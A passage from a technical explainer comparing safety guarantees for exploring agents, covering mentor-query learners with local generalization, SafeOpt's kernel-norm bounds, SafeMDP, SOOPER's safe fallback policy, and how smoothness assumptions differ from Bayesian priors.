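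The agent can make mistakes only in a bucket that contains a point where the mentor's action changes. Each mistake there causes a loss of at most L/g, and the bucket lasts for at most T/g steps, so the bucket's total loss is at most LT/g². After a split, the half that contains the change point can add at most half as much loss, and so on, so the total loss for each change point is at most 2LT/g².

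Suppose the run lasts a million steps, inputs lie between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the mentor's action changes at a single point. With g = 4,500, the extra chance of catastrophe is at most 10%, and the agent makes at most 22,500 queries, about 2% of the steps.

The bound holds even if an opponent chooses every input. In ordinary online learning, an opponent can force endless mistakes about where a threshold lies. The opponent can do the same here, but the mistakes must fall closer and closer to the threshold, where local generalization makes them almost harmless. Some policy classes that are unlearnable under the standard theory are therefore learnable with a mentor and local generalization.

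### When actions change what happens next

So far, the mentor faces the same inputs as the agent, so the comparison doesn't penalize the agent for entering traps the mentor would have avoided. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extend the result to Markov decision processes, environments in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. There can be infinitely many states, some moves may be irreversible, and nobody resets the agent. The agent collects rewards between 0 and 1, and regret compares its total with that of a mentor who follows a separate path from the same start.

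The Lipschitz assumption now applies to transition probabilities. If the agent copies an action the mentor took in a state at distance d, its probability of moving into any given set of states differs from the mentor's by at most Ld, where L is the Lipschitz constant. Copying therefore adds at most Ld to the probability of falling into a trap at that step.

The algorithm stays the same. For any choice of a set of states at each step, the proof uses an artificial payoff equal to the probability that the next state is in that step's set. This payoff satisfies local generalization, so the safety bound applies to it. The agent receives no information about payoffs, so its behaviour doesn't depend on them, and the bound applies to every choice of sets at once. Therefore, at every step, the agent's probability of being in any set of states differs from the mentor's by at most R, the bound on the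 total shortfall in payoffs.

At each step, the agent therefore loses at most R in expected reward from being in different states from the mentor, and at most 1 more if it takes a different action from the one the mentor would take in the same state. The total regret is at most M + T·R, where M is the expected number of mistakes. On a line with T = 10,000 and L = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is 10 + 1,000, or about a tenth of the available reward. In general, regret grows roughly as L·T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the average regret per step goes to zero as T grows.

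The bound on states also protects against ruin late in the run, which low average regret does not. If the set consists of all the states from which the agent can't recover, then at any step, including the last, the agent's chance of being in one of them is at most R higher than the mentor's. R goes to zero as the planned run gets longer.

In this setting, the inputs are smooth only if the environment spreads the next state widely enough, relative to the reference distribution, after every action. A machine that moves predictably between a great many exact states violates this condition, so its designers need a class with finite Littlestone dimension.

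Unlike Kosoy's agent, this one only aims to match its mentor and may inherit the mentor's mistakes. In return, the theorem allows infinitely many states and a mentor who sometimes does lasting harm.

### What the designers must know in advance

Designers can run the agent without knowing L, because r depends only on T and n, but they need L to calculate how safe the agent is. The agent behaves the same way whether L is 1 or 10, but the bound on its extra risk is ten times larger when L is 10. To offset that increase with the published settings, the run would have to be 10⁴ times longer on a line and 10²² times longer in ten dimensions.

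The designers do need to know a class of policies that contains the mentor's. This is a realizability assumption, like the Bayesian requirement that the prior include the true world, but it concerns only the mentor's behaviour. The learner in the later paper replaces the class with a finite set of policies that approximates it. It gives them equal starting weights, which one might read as a prior, and lowers the weight of each policy that disagrees with the mentor on a training query. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues acknowledge that constructing this set takes a lot of computation. The set can contain up to (41T)ᵈ policies, which for T = 10,000 and d = 5 is about 10²⁸. The agent avoids the computation needed for Bayesian inference over worlds, but the version in the theorem would often be impractical too.

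Risk accumulates over the run, so the total can be small only if the designers choose r and k for the run's planned length. In the Littlestone case, they could instead have the agent make training queries at a fixed share p of steps. The learner would then make at most d/p mistakes on average however long the run lasted, and the extra chance of catastrophe would never exceed dLr/p. With d = 5, L = 1, r = 0.0001 and p = 1%, that is a lifetime limit of 5%. Like Cohen and Hutter's bound, this limit doesn't depend on the horizon, but the agent would have to keep asking at 1% of steps forever.

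The agent must also perfectly measure the distance from each new input to its nearest stored example. In practice, this means reliably detecting unfamiliar situations, which Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues describe as a major open problem. If the agent mistakes an unfamiliar input for a familiar one, it may act on an example that is far away, and the limit of Lr no longer applies.

Even a perfect detector is of limited use if no mentor is available to answer. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to abstain. At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts or does nothing. The reward for acting is L-Lipschitz, so similar inputs give similar results, and the agent learns by acting only when it can guarantee that a mistake would not be catastrophic. The regret bound still depends exponentially on the dimension n, and Plaut considers it most meaningful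 when n is small.

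## How does a kernel-norm bound keep every trial safe?

An agent with no mentor can still avoid catastrophe if it can measure how close each trial came to the safety limit. In the earlier controller-tuning example, the agent starts from settings that the engineers know are safe. Each setting x has an unknown safety value f(x), and a setting whose value is below the limit may break the machine. The agent measures f(x) at each trial and moves only to settings that it can certify as safe from its measurements.

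*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, a popular algorithm of this kind. In SafeOpt, f also measures performance, so the agent looks for the setting with the highest f without trying any setting where f is below the limit.

### Certifying new settings

Suppose the measurements are exact and f has a Lipschitz constant of L = 2. If the agent measures a value 0.3 above the limit, f can't fall to the limit within a distance of 0.3/2 = 0.15, so the agent certifies every setting within that distance. It can then try a setting at the edge, and if the value there is 0.2 above the limit, it certifies settings up to 0.1 further out. The certified region keeps growing until it approaches the true boundary.

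If the true slope is 4, the value at the edge of the first region could be 0.3 − 4 × 0.15 = −0.3, or 0.3 below the limit. The correct radius would have been 0.075. An agent that underestimates L may therefore break the machine on its second trial.

Even with the right L, the agent can't cross a strip of unsafe settings to reach better ones on the other side. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best setting an agent could reach by certified steps, which may be much worse than the best setting overall.

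### Kernels and their norms

A kernel k(x, y) measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where r is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is a length scale chosen by the designers. It equals 1 for identical inputs, about 0.61 for inputs one length scale apart and about 0.01 at three length scales. For fixed y, its graph against x is a smooth bump centred on y.

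Each kernel defines a space of functions, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. It contains every function built by adding up bumps with different centres and heights, including negative heights, along with certain limits of such sums. With the Gaussian kernel, these functions can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as one likes.

The norm of a function in this space measures its size and roughness. For a sum of bumps with heights aᵢ and centres xᵢ, the squared norm is the sum of aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs i and j, including i = j. A single Gaussian bump of height 3 has a norm of 3.

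Steep functions have large norms because they need large bumps that nearly cancel. Suppose a function has to rise by 1 between two points. If the points have a similarity of 0.5, a bump of height 1 at one point and a bump of height −1 at the other are enough, and the norm is 1. If the similarity is 0.98, the bumps overlap almost completely, so they need heights of 25 and −25 to produce the same rise, and the norm is 5.

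The kernel norm bound, B, is an upper limit on the norm of f. A small B means that f must be smooth, as measured by the chosen kernel.

### From a norm bound to a Lipschitz bound

A bound on the norm limits how much f can differ between any two inputs. The proof uses the inner product, which generalises the dot product of two arrows. Write k_x for the bump centred on x. The function space has the special property that the inner product of f with k_x equals f(x). The difference f(x) − f(y) is therefore the inner product of f with k_x − k_y. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two norms, so

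|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖k_x − k_y‖ ≤ B · d_k(x, y)

Here d_k(x, y) is the norm of k_x − k_y, which equals √(k(x, x) + k(y, y) − 2k(x, y)). It acts as a distance between inputs, so B is a Lipschitz constant for f in this distance. Two points with a similarity of 0.98 are 0.2 apart, so a function with a norm of 5 can change by at most 1 between them. The pair of tall bumps changes by exactly 1.

Fiedler (2023) gives this proof in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* and calls the result folklore, but warns that the kernel's distance may have little to do with ordinary distance. For the Gaussian kernel, d_k is at most r/ℓ, so f has an ordinary Lipschitz constant of at most B/ℓ. If B = 2 and ℓ = 1, this bound is L = 2, as in the earlier example.

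Other kernels give no such constant. With the kernel exp(−r/ℓ) and B = ℓ = 1, f could change by up to 0.14 over a distance of 0.01 and up to 0.014 over a distance of 0.0001. The possible slope rises from 14 to 141, and it grows without limit as the distance shrinks.

SafeOpt avoids this problem by assuming an ordinary Lipschitz constant L as well as a norm bound B. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) instead certifies settings with B · d_k, which removes the need for L, and estimates B from data.

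### How noise widens the safety margin

Real measurements are noisy, so the agent doesn't know f exactly even at settings it has tried. SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, to its measurements. The fit gives an estimate of f and an uncertainty σ at every setting, with σ small near well-measured settings and larger elsewhere. The agent draws a confidence band that extends b·σ above and below the estimate.

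If the measurements were exact, b = B would be enough, because a function with a norm of at most B can't differ from the estimate by more than Bσ. Noisy measurements require a wider band, and *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) recommends setting b to B plus a noise term. That term grows with the size of the noise and the amount of data, and it also grows if the designers demand a smaller probability of failure, δ.

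Suppose the estimate at some setting is 0.5 above the limit, σ is 0.05, B is 2 and the noise term is also 2. The band extends (2 + 2) × 0.05 = 0.2 either way, so its lower edge is 0.3 above the limit. With L = 2, the agent certifies a radius of 0.15, as in the noiseless example. With B = 6, the lower edge is only 0.1 above the limit and the radius shrinks to 0.05. With B = 8, the lower edge is at the limit and the agent can't certify any settings around this one.

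Sui and colleagues use an older formula, which gives a far wider band. If B bounds the norm, as here, their b is the square root of 2B² + 300γ log³(t/δ), where t is the number of the trial and γ measures how much t trials could reveal about f. Even with γ = 1 and δ = 0.01, b is more than 300 at the tenth trial. The noise term is then much larger than any moderate value of B, and the agent may need an enormous number of measurements before it can certify anything new.

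At each trial, SafeOpt considers the certified settings that might be best and those where a good result could certify new settings. It tries the one with the widest band.

### One guarantee for the whole run

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe. After a finite number of trials, the agent also finds a setting whose value is within a chosen margin of the best it could safely reach. The theorem assumes that B and L are valid bounds, that the starting settings are safe and that the noise is bounded and averages zero.

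Most of the safety proof shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the band contains f at every setting and every trial. The rest is a short induction. The starting settings are safe by assumption. Suppose that every setting certified so far is safe, and the agent uses one of them, x, to certify a new setting, x′. The true value at x is at least the lower edge of the band there. The value at x′ is lower by at most L times the distance between them, and the agent certified x′ only because the lower edge at x minus that amount was still at or above the limit. So x′ is safe too, and the same argument applies to every later step.

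The failure probability δ therefore covers the whole run. With δ = 0.01, the chance of even one unsafe trial is at most 1%, whether there are ten trials or a million. Cohen and Hutter's bound also covers the whole run, but its probability depends on the prior weight of the true world. In SafeOpt, f is a fixed function and only the measurement noise is random. The 1% doesn't include the possibility that the designers chose B or L badly.

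Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a standard optimizer that had no safety rule, using film ratings and data from rats with spinal cord injuries. In the film test, both algorithms started from one user's top rating for *Return of the Jedi*. The standard optimizer's fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, scored below the safety limit, while SafeOpt's first four all scored above it. In the rat test, the goal was to find electrode arrangements, each described by four numbers, that produced strong muscle activity while avoiding poor responses, since bad arrangements are often painful. The standard optimizer soon chose unsafe arrangements, while SafeOpt explored a large part of the safe region.

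Success in such tests doesn't confirm the theorem, because, as far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every earlier implementation replaced the proven band width with a rule of thumb, such as fixing b at 2 or 3. They measured the effect by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function generated with a norm of 10:

| Band width | Runs with an unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| b fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
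| Proven formula with the true norm | 0 |
| Proven formula with the norm set to 2.5 | 1,338 |

With δ = 0.01, the theorem would allow about 100 failures. Setting B to a quarter of its true value produced 13 times as many, even though the formula was otherwise correct.

### States with no way back

SafeOpt treats each trial as a fresh start, so the agent can move directly from any setting to any other. A robot on the ground can't do this. It may have to cross dangerous terrain to reach a safe place, or it may enter a place that is harmless in itself but has no safe exit.

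*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extends the method to such cases with an algorithm called SafeMDP. The agent enters a new state only if it can certify the state as safe, reach it from the states it already considers safe, and return to them by a certified path. For example, it would stay out of a crater with a safe, reachable floor if it could not certify a path back out. The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state or gets stuck, and that it eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy.

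This protection against traps depends on the strong assumption that the agent knows in advance exactly where each action leads, with no randomness, and that only the safety values are unknown. The agent can then check for a way back before it moves. In the two-environment example, where the agent doesn't know which action leads to the trap, SafeMDP could help only if nearby measurements revealed the danger first.

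Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP in a simulation of a Mars rover, using real data for 120 by 70 metres of terrain. The rover can travel 20 metres before an operator can send new instructions. It can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the researchers set the limit at 25 degrees to be cautious. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action. A version that didn't require a way back soon got stuck, and one without the slope limit crossed the edge of a crater and attempted an unsafe move.

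The simulation used a much narrower band than the theorem requires. The researchers say they were aiming for safety at each step rather than over the whole run, so the guarantee on total risk doesn't cover this experiment.

### A safe policy to fall back on

The agent in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need to know where its actions lead. It starts with a cautious policy that is safe but performs poorly, which engineers might train in a simulator or from old data. Wendl and colleagues call this a "policy prior". It is a way of behaving and, unlike the Bayesian priors discussed earlier, assigns no probabilities to possible worlds.

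The algorithm, SOOPER, learns a model of how the robot moves. The norm bound B now applies to the rule that determines the next state rather than to a safety value. As in SafeOpt, the bound gives a confidence band around the learned model, and the agent treats every rule inside the band as possible. The theory also assumes Gaussian noise, known Lipschitz constants for the movement rule, reward and cost, and a starting policy that is safe under every rule the agent initially considers possible.

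Safety here means keeping the expected total cost of an episode within a budget. Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the safe policy. If the sum is below the budget, it takes the action; otherwise, it follows the safe policy.

Suppose the budget is 1 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 0.4. Its model predicts a further cost of 0.3 if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the safe policy. The agent then adds 0.2 for the model's uncertainty. The total is 0.9, so the agent takes the action. If the uncertainty added 0.4, the total would be 1.1 and the safe policy would take over. As the model improves, the uncertainty shrinks and the agent can take its proposed actions more often.

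The agent practises inside its learned model, where risky behaviour does no harm. Each practice run ends when the safe policy would have taken over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward that policy would have earned. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the safe policy whenever it can do better by itself. A bonus for visiting situations where the model is uncertain encourages it to collect useful data. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode meets the budget. For kernels under which the agent learns fast enough, its average regret per episode also goes to zero.

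SOOPER was the only one of four methods to stay within the budget on all five simulated tasks, in which the real dynamics differed from those used to train the starting policy. It was also trained on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car met the safety constraint throughout and ended with about twice the reward of the starting policy. These experiments replaced the kernel model with a group of neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. The results are good evidence that the fallback rule works in practice, but they don't test whether anyone could have supplied a valid B.

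A budget for expected cost also protects only weakly against catastrophe. Suppose a crash costs 1, everything else costs 0 and the budget is 0.05. A policy with a 5% chance of crashing in each episode would meet the budget, but it would have only about a 0.6% chance of completing 100 episodes without a crash. The designers would have to set the budget low enough to account for the total number of episodes. The method also resets the agent after each episode, and Wendl and colleagues leave learning without resets to future work.

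### Measurements in place of a mentor

SafeOpt and the agent of Plaut, Zhu and Russell both rely on smoothness, but they need different things from their designers.

| | SafeOpt | Agent with a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | At least one safe setting | A class of policies that contains the mentor's |
| During the run | A measured safety value after each trial | Answers to queries |
| Use of the smoothness bound | Deciding what to try | Calculating the risk |
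| Standard of performance | Best setting it can safely reach | The mentor |

Safety measurements must reveal danger before anything goes wrong. A rover can measure a slope of 20 degrees and infer that the ground nearby is probably passable. A coding agent about to delete the wrong directory may have no comparable measurement, because its earlier commands can all be harmless. A mentor could still help in that case, since the mentor-based agent never needs to observe how safe its actions were.

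An underestimate of L is also more dangerous in SafeOpt, because it can directly cause the algorithm to try an unsafe setting. It doesn't change the mentor-based agent's behaviour.

In return, SafeOpt needs no human help once started, and it can find better settings than any its designers knew. SOOPER has the same advantage, and its safe policy does part of a mentor's job by taking over when the agent's own plan looks too risky. In the earlier fuse example, the pessimistic agent could light the fuse, after which nobody, including its mentor, could prevent the explosion. SOOPER estimates what would happen if the safe policy took over *after* the proposed action, so it would not light the fuse if its model predicted the explosion and the budget didn't allow for it.

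## Can one assumption be translated into the other?

A smoothness bound is partly like a prior. A prior favours some possibilities over others, and a smoothness bound allows some functions and excludes the rest. Some priors also imply a smoothness bound, and the mentor-based learner starts from weights that work much like a prior. But the two kinds of guarantee weaken by very different amounts when the truth is something the learner initially treated as unlikely.

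### Covering every smooth function with a finite list

Suppose an unknown function with Lipschitz constant L = 1 gives the safety of one action, between 0 and 1, at every point on a line of length 1. Mark a point every 0.1 and round the function's value there to the nearest tenth. The function changes by at most 0.1 between neighbouring marks, so the rounded value rises by a tenth, falls by a tenth or stays the same. With eleven possible starting values and three choices at each of ten steps, there are at most about 650,000 rounded functions. Every function that satisfies the Lipschitz bound lies within 0.1 of one of them.

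A much shorter list would miss some payoff functions, because with 1,000 sections the coin tosses in Plaut, Zhu and Russell's impossibility proof can already produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different ones, all with the same L.

In general, let ε be the accuracy required of the list. Each dimension then divides into about L/ε intervals, so n dimensions give about (L/ε)ⁿ cells. Each cell needs roughly one bit, for "higher" or "lower", so the list has about 2 to the power (L/ε)ⁿ entries. A uniform prior over the list gives each entry a tiny weight. If L/ε is 10, the weight is about 2⁻¹⁰ on a line, 2⁻¹⁰⁰ on a square and 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ in a cube.

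Even the weight for the square is far too small for the pessimistic agent. If w(μ) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and c_E is as large as 1, limiting the chance of failure to 1% requires 1 − β to be at most about 8 × 10⁻³³.

### Why an approximation is not the truth

Cohen and Hutter's theorem requires the prior to give the true environment positive probability. The list almost always contains only a function close to the true one, so the uniform prior gives the true function a probability of zero.

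A model that approximates the truth well can lose its weight, even though the true model would have kept it. Suppose an alarm sounds with probability 0.5 in familiar situations, and a model that is nearly right everywhere predicts 0.6. A rival model predicts exactly 0.5 in those situations but is badly wrong about situations the agent hasn't met. The good model loses about 2% of its weight relative to the rival with each observation, so after 1,000 observations its relative weight has fallen by a factor of about 700 million. The martingale argument doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to the model that generates the data.

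Small errors also add up over a run. If an entry's risk estimate is off by up to ε at each step, the total error over T steps can reach Tε. To keep that total to 1% over 10,000 steps, ε must be one in a million. With L = 1, a list for the square then has about 10¹² cells, and each entry's weight is about 2 to the power −10¹².

No prior can give positive probability to every L-Lipschitz function, however many functions it lists. It can do so for only countably many functions, because at most 1,000 can each have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, at most a million can each have a probability of one in a million or more, and so on. The L-Lipschitz functions are uncountable, since even the straight lines with slopes between 0 and L are uncountable. Cohen and Hutter avoid this problem by considering only environments that a computer can simulate, which are countable. A Lipschitz bound doesn't have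 this restriction.

The mentor-based agent never observes a payoff, so it would never update a prior over payoff functions unless the designers also assumed some link between payoffs and the mentor's choices.

### One mistake per bit

The mentor-based learner does keep a weighted list, but the list contains policies the mentor might be following rather than payoff functions. A simplified example shows how a small starting weight affects this kind of learner. Suppose the list has 2¹⁰⁰ policies with equal weights, the mentor follows one of them exactly, and the learner sees the mentor's action after every step. The learner proposes the action favored by policies with more total weight, then deletes every policy that was wrong.

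Whenever the learner makes a mistake, policies holding at least half of the remaining weight chose the wrong action, and the learner deletes them. It never deletes the mentor's policy, which began with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. After 100 mistakes only that policy can be left, so the learner makes at most 100 mistakes. In general, if the mentor's policy starts with weight w, the learner makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes.

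The learner in Plaut, Zhu and Russell trains on a random share p of steps and lowers the weights of policies instead of deleting them. It makes at most 2 ln(N)/p² more mistakes than the best of the N policies on its list, or about 14,000 more when N = 2¹⁰⁰ and p = 0.1. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues reduce the limit to log₂(N)/p, or 1,000 mistakes for the same N and p, if the mentor's policy is on the list.

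These weights behave like Bayesian probabilities for an unreliable mentor. With two actions, lowering a policy's weight by 3% after each disagreement matches Bayes' rule for a mentor who departs from the policy at random on about 49% of steps. The proof does not require the mentor to behave this way, because it uses the weights only to count mistakes, and the count is valid for any mentor policy on the list.

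The gentle adjustment also lets the learner use an approximate list. Suppose the best policy on the list disagrees with the mentor on one input in a thousand, and inputs are uniformly random. Over 10,000 steps, that disagreement adds about ten mistakes. In the Bayesian argument, the same kind of mismatch would mean that the true model, which the theorem requires, is missing.

Smoothness then limits the loss from each mistake to Lr, where r is the agent's distance threshold. With 1,000 mistakes, L = 1 and r = 0.00001, the total loss is at most 1%. If p = 0.1, halving the starting weight of the mentor's policy allows ten more mistakes, which raises that limit to 1.01%.

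### What a fatal mistake costs

Halving the weight w(μ) in the pessimistic agent's bound, (1 − β)/(c_E·w(μ)), doubles the bound. At a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the factor 1/w(μ) is about 10³⁰, whereas log₂(1/w(μ)) is 100. The difference between depending on 1/w(μ) and depending on its logarithm is the central technical difference between the two families of guarantee, and it comes from how much damage a single mistake can do.

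Suppose a building has 1,000 rooms and action a is fatal in exactly one of them. An agent has a model for each possibility, each with a prior weight of 1/1,000. If the mistake were recoverable, the agent could take action a in every room and err only once. Because the mistake is fatal, the agent must ask about up to 999 rooms before it can be sure of the last one. It can skip some rooms only by accepting a proportionate risk of the fatal mistake, so better reasoning can't reduce the number of questions much.

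The same penalty appears in the pessimistic agent's proof. At β = 0.99, the agent adds models until they hold more than 99% of the posterior, so at the start it keeps 991 and ignores nine. Averaged over the prior, the chance that it has ignored the true model is 0.9%. But if the true model is one of those nine, the agent may walk into the fatal room and take action a. To protect it in all 1,000 worlds, the designers must make 1 − β smaller than 1/1,000, the weight of a single model. The factor 1/w(μ) converts a small average risk into a limit on the risk in one particular world.

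Researchers have studied this problem without reference to catastrophe. Li, Littman and Walsh, in *Knows What It Knows*, introduced a framework in which every prediction the learner makes must be accurate, but it may answer "I don't know" instead of predicting. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes this as the case in which an error incurs infinite loss and abstaining incurs finite loss. For K probabilistic models, *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) gives an algorithm that abstains at most on the order of K ln K times for a fixed accuracy and failure probability. With equal weights, K is 1/w, so the bound on abstentions is again roughly 1/w rather than ln(1/w).

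Kosoy's delegating agent has the same drawback. To keep the chance of deleting the true hypothesis below a fixed limit, the designers must shrink the deletion threshold in proportion to 1/N, and the bound on queries then grows as N ln N.

Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent looks like an exception, because the bound on its safety handovers grows only with ln(1/w(μ)). Its finite penalty M limits the loss from each prediction error, but M must grow exponentially with the length of the event's description. Bayesian agents can therefore have a logarithmic bound too, provided something limits the damage from each error. Local generalization limits that damage to Lr, but a prior alone does not limit it.

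The smoothness assumption can't be restated as an assumption about the learner's starting weights, because the two impossibility proofs show that the mentor-based guarantee needs both local generalization and a learnable mentor.

### One algorithm under two assumptions

The two approaches match most closely for Gaussian processes, because a Gaussian process can serve as a prior and its kernel also defines a norm. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) analyses the same algorithm, GP-UCB, under each assumption. GP-UCB fits a Gaussian process to its measurements and tries the setting where the estimate plus b times the uncertainty σ is highest. It has no safety rule, but SafeOpt uses the same kind of confidence band.

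In one analysis, the unknown function f is a random draw from the Gaussian process, and the noise is Gaussian with a known variance. In the other, f is any function whose norm is at most B, and the noise need only be bounded and average zero given the past. The algorithm still uses the Gaussian process as its prior in the second case, even though that prior is wrong.

The two assumptions lead to very different band widths. Suppose there are 1,000 possible settings and δ, the permitted chance of failure, is 1%. At the tenth trial, b is about 5.8 if f comes from the prior, but more than 300 under SafeOpt's norm-bound formula. Much of this gap comes from the method of proof, since later formulas for norm bounds are far tighter. Performance under a norm bound is also unsettled. *On the Suboptimality of GP-UCB under Polynomial Effective Optimism* (2023) reports that the best known regret guarantee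 for GP-UCB exceeds the proven lower limit for all algorithms by a factor that grows as a power of T.

The 1% also means something different in each case. Suppose a factory has 1,000 machines, each with its own safety function. If the functions are drawn from the prior, the guarantee allows the algorithm to fail on about ten machines on average, and those could be the ones with unusual functions, on which it would fail every time. Under a valid norm bound, every machine has at least a 99% chance of success, because only the measurement noise is random. Dividing the 1% by a function's prior probability would turn the average guarantee into one for that function, as with the 1,000 rooms. But Gaussian processes with the usual kernels give every individual function a probability of zero, so this division is impossible.

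The algorithms look alike because σ has two meanings. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) traces both to a single identity. With exact measurements, σ at an untested setting is the typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimate if f is a draw from the prior. It is also the largest possible error if f has a norm of at most 1. If σ is 0.05, a function with a norm of 2 can differ from the estimate by at most 0.1, while a draw from the prior differs by more than 0.1 about 5% of the time.

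### Why a random draw has infinite norm

Every function in the kernel's space is a sum of basic functions, each with a norm of 1 and multiplied by a coefficient. The function's squared norm is the sum of its squared coefficients. In a draw from a Gaussian process, each coefficient is an independent sample from the standard normal distribution, so its square averages 1. The sum of the first 100 terms therefore has an average squared norm of 100, which rises to 10,000 for the first 10,000 terms.

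If the kernel's space has infinitely many dimensions, as the Gaussian kernel's does, this sum grows without limit. Kanagawa and colleagues caution that the calculation is only a heuristic, because the series converges in a weaker sense than the norm requires. The rigorous result is a zero-one law. Under mild conditions, a draw belongs to a given space of this kind with probability either 0 or 1. The probability is 0 for the kernel's own space when that space is infinite-dimensional.

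A designer who believes the Gaussian-process prior must therefore believe that every finite norm bound B is false. Srinivas and colleagues point out that neither of their theorems covers the other.

The conflict disappears in a finite-dimensional space. Suppose f is a weighted sum of four inputs, with each weight drawn from the standard normal distribution. Its norm is then at most 4 with a probability of about 99.7%, so the designers could use B = 4 and add about 0.3 percentage points to the chance of failure. The same calculation shows why results from a computer's grid of settings can be misleading. The smoothest function through the values of a random draw has a norm of about 10 on a grid of 100 settings and about 100 on a grid of 10,000, so a value of B that is large enough for the coarse grid can be far too small for the fine one.

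### Where the translation works

A random draw may still belong to a space slightly larger than the kernel's. For the Gaussian kernel, Kanagawa and colleagues show that this larger space can be extremely close to the original, and draws are infinitely differentiable. For the Matérn kernels, a common family that allows rougher functions, draws have about n/2 fewer derivatives than the functions in the kernel's space, where n is the number of input variables.

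The draw has a finite norm in the larger space, so some bound B on that norm holds with 99% probability. The designers would have to measure the norm with the larger space's kernel and would still have to calculate B.

Some priors also imply a Lipschitz bound. Srinivas and colleagues assume that, for each input variable, the probability that the slope of a function drawn from the prior exceeds L is at most a·exp(−(L/b)²), where a and b depend on the kernel. This assumption holds for sufficiently smooth kernels, including the Gaussian kernel. If a and b are both 1 and there is only one input variable, the slope exceeds 3 with probability at most about 0.01%. The designers could then use L = 3 and count that 0.01% as part of the total risk. The assumption doesn't hold for the kernel exp(−r/ℓ), because functions drawn with it are too jagged to have a slope.

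The reverse translation, from a Lipschitz assumption to a prior with a Gaussian kernel, fails. The function |x − 0.5| is Lipschitz with L = 1 but has a corner, and draws from this prior have no corners. The prior therefore gives probability zero to the set of functions with corners, although some of its draws come very close to them. A safety guarantee for every L-Lipschitz function has to cover functions with corners too.

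### Cliffs and rankings

A prior can include worlds where reward drops more abruptly than any finite Lipschitz constant L allows. The twin worlds in Cohen and Hutter's proof are an extreme case, because reward can drop even in a situation arbitrarily similar to earlier safe ones. A short computer program can describe such a drop, so a prior over programs gives it positive weight.

Including cliffs in the prior makes the agent slower to trust its experience. Suppose a pressure vessel has been perfectly safe at 100 and 101 units of pressure, and L is 0.001 per unit. Under the smoothness assumption, the risk at 100.5 is at most 0.05%. An agent whose prior includes a cliff at 100.5 can't rule out the cliff from those two tests. It has to rely on the cliff's low prior weight, ask its mentor or avoid that pressure.

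Unlike a prior, a smoothness bound doesn't rank the functions it allows. This is an advantage when the truth is complicated. If describing the true world takes 20 more bits, its prior weight may be a million times smaller and Cohen and Hutter's bound a million times weaker. A Lipschitz guarantee is equally strong for a simple function and a very irregular one, as long as both have the same L and the mentor's policy is no harder to learn.

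But without a ranking of hypotheses, the agent can't extend a pattern beyond the region it has tested. Suppose every tenth tile on a long floor is weak. After the mentor shows the way across the first 50 tiles, a prior that favours short programs may already give most of its weight to the correct rule, which also covers tile 500. A Lipschitz bound based on position along the floor gives no useful information about tile 500 until the mentor shows the agent a nearby tile.

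## Can prior mass on the truth be justified for a real agent?

Nearly all the Bayesian guarantees hold only if the true world is on the agent's list of hypotheses. Designers can make the list so long that it almost certainly includes the truth, or keep it short enough for a computer to search, but each choice has a serious drawback.

### Too many worlds or too few

Cohen and Hutter favour the long list of candidate worlds. It very probably includes the truth, since nobody has found a physical process that a computer with unlimited time couldn't simulate. But it gives the truth very little weight. Under the usual weighting by program length, a world whose shortest program fills one page of 2,000 characters (16,000 bits) has a prior weight of about 10⁻⁴⁸⁰⁰.

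A short list is far easier to compute with, but Plaut, Zhu and Russell call it unrealistic in many real settings. Appel and Kosoy (2025) explain in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an exact description of the physical world would need an astronomical number of states. Any family of models that included such a description would be too large to search, because the world performs far more computation than the agent can.

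Designers might compromise by listing every program that runs within a time limit. Such a list may still leave out the truth, because the agent is part of the world. To simulate that world exactly, a program would have to simulate an agent that searches the whole list, which takes longer than any program on the list is allowed to run. An agent can't specify a hypothesis that needs more computation than the agent itself, a problem Gelb (2025) calls irreflexivity in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*.

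One reader of Gelb's post objected that an agent needn't simulate a hypothesis to learn that it is true. Suppose a hidden rule assigns a number to any network of points. The number is the size of either the largest group in which all the points are connected to each other or the largest group in which none are. Both are very hard to compute for large networks, but a learner can find out which rule is in use by asking about a network of n points that are all connected to each other. The answer is n under the first rule and 1 under the second. Someone in the same discussion accepted the example but replied that such cases are rare and contrived, and that nobody could write down a list of hypotheses that a computer can learn from and that also contains an exact description of the universe.

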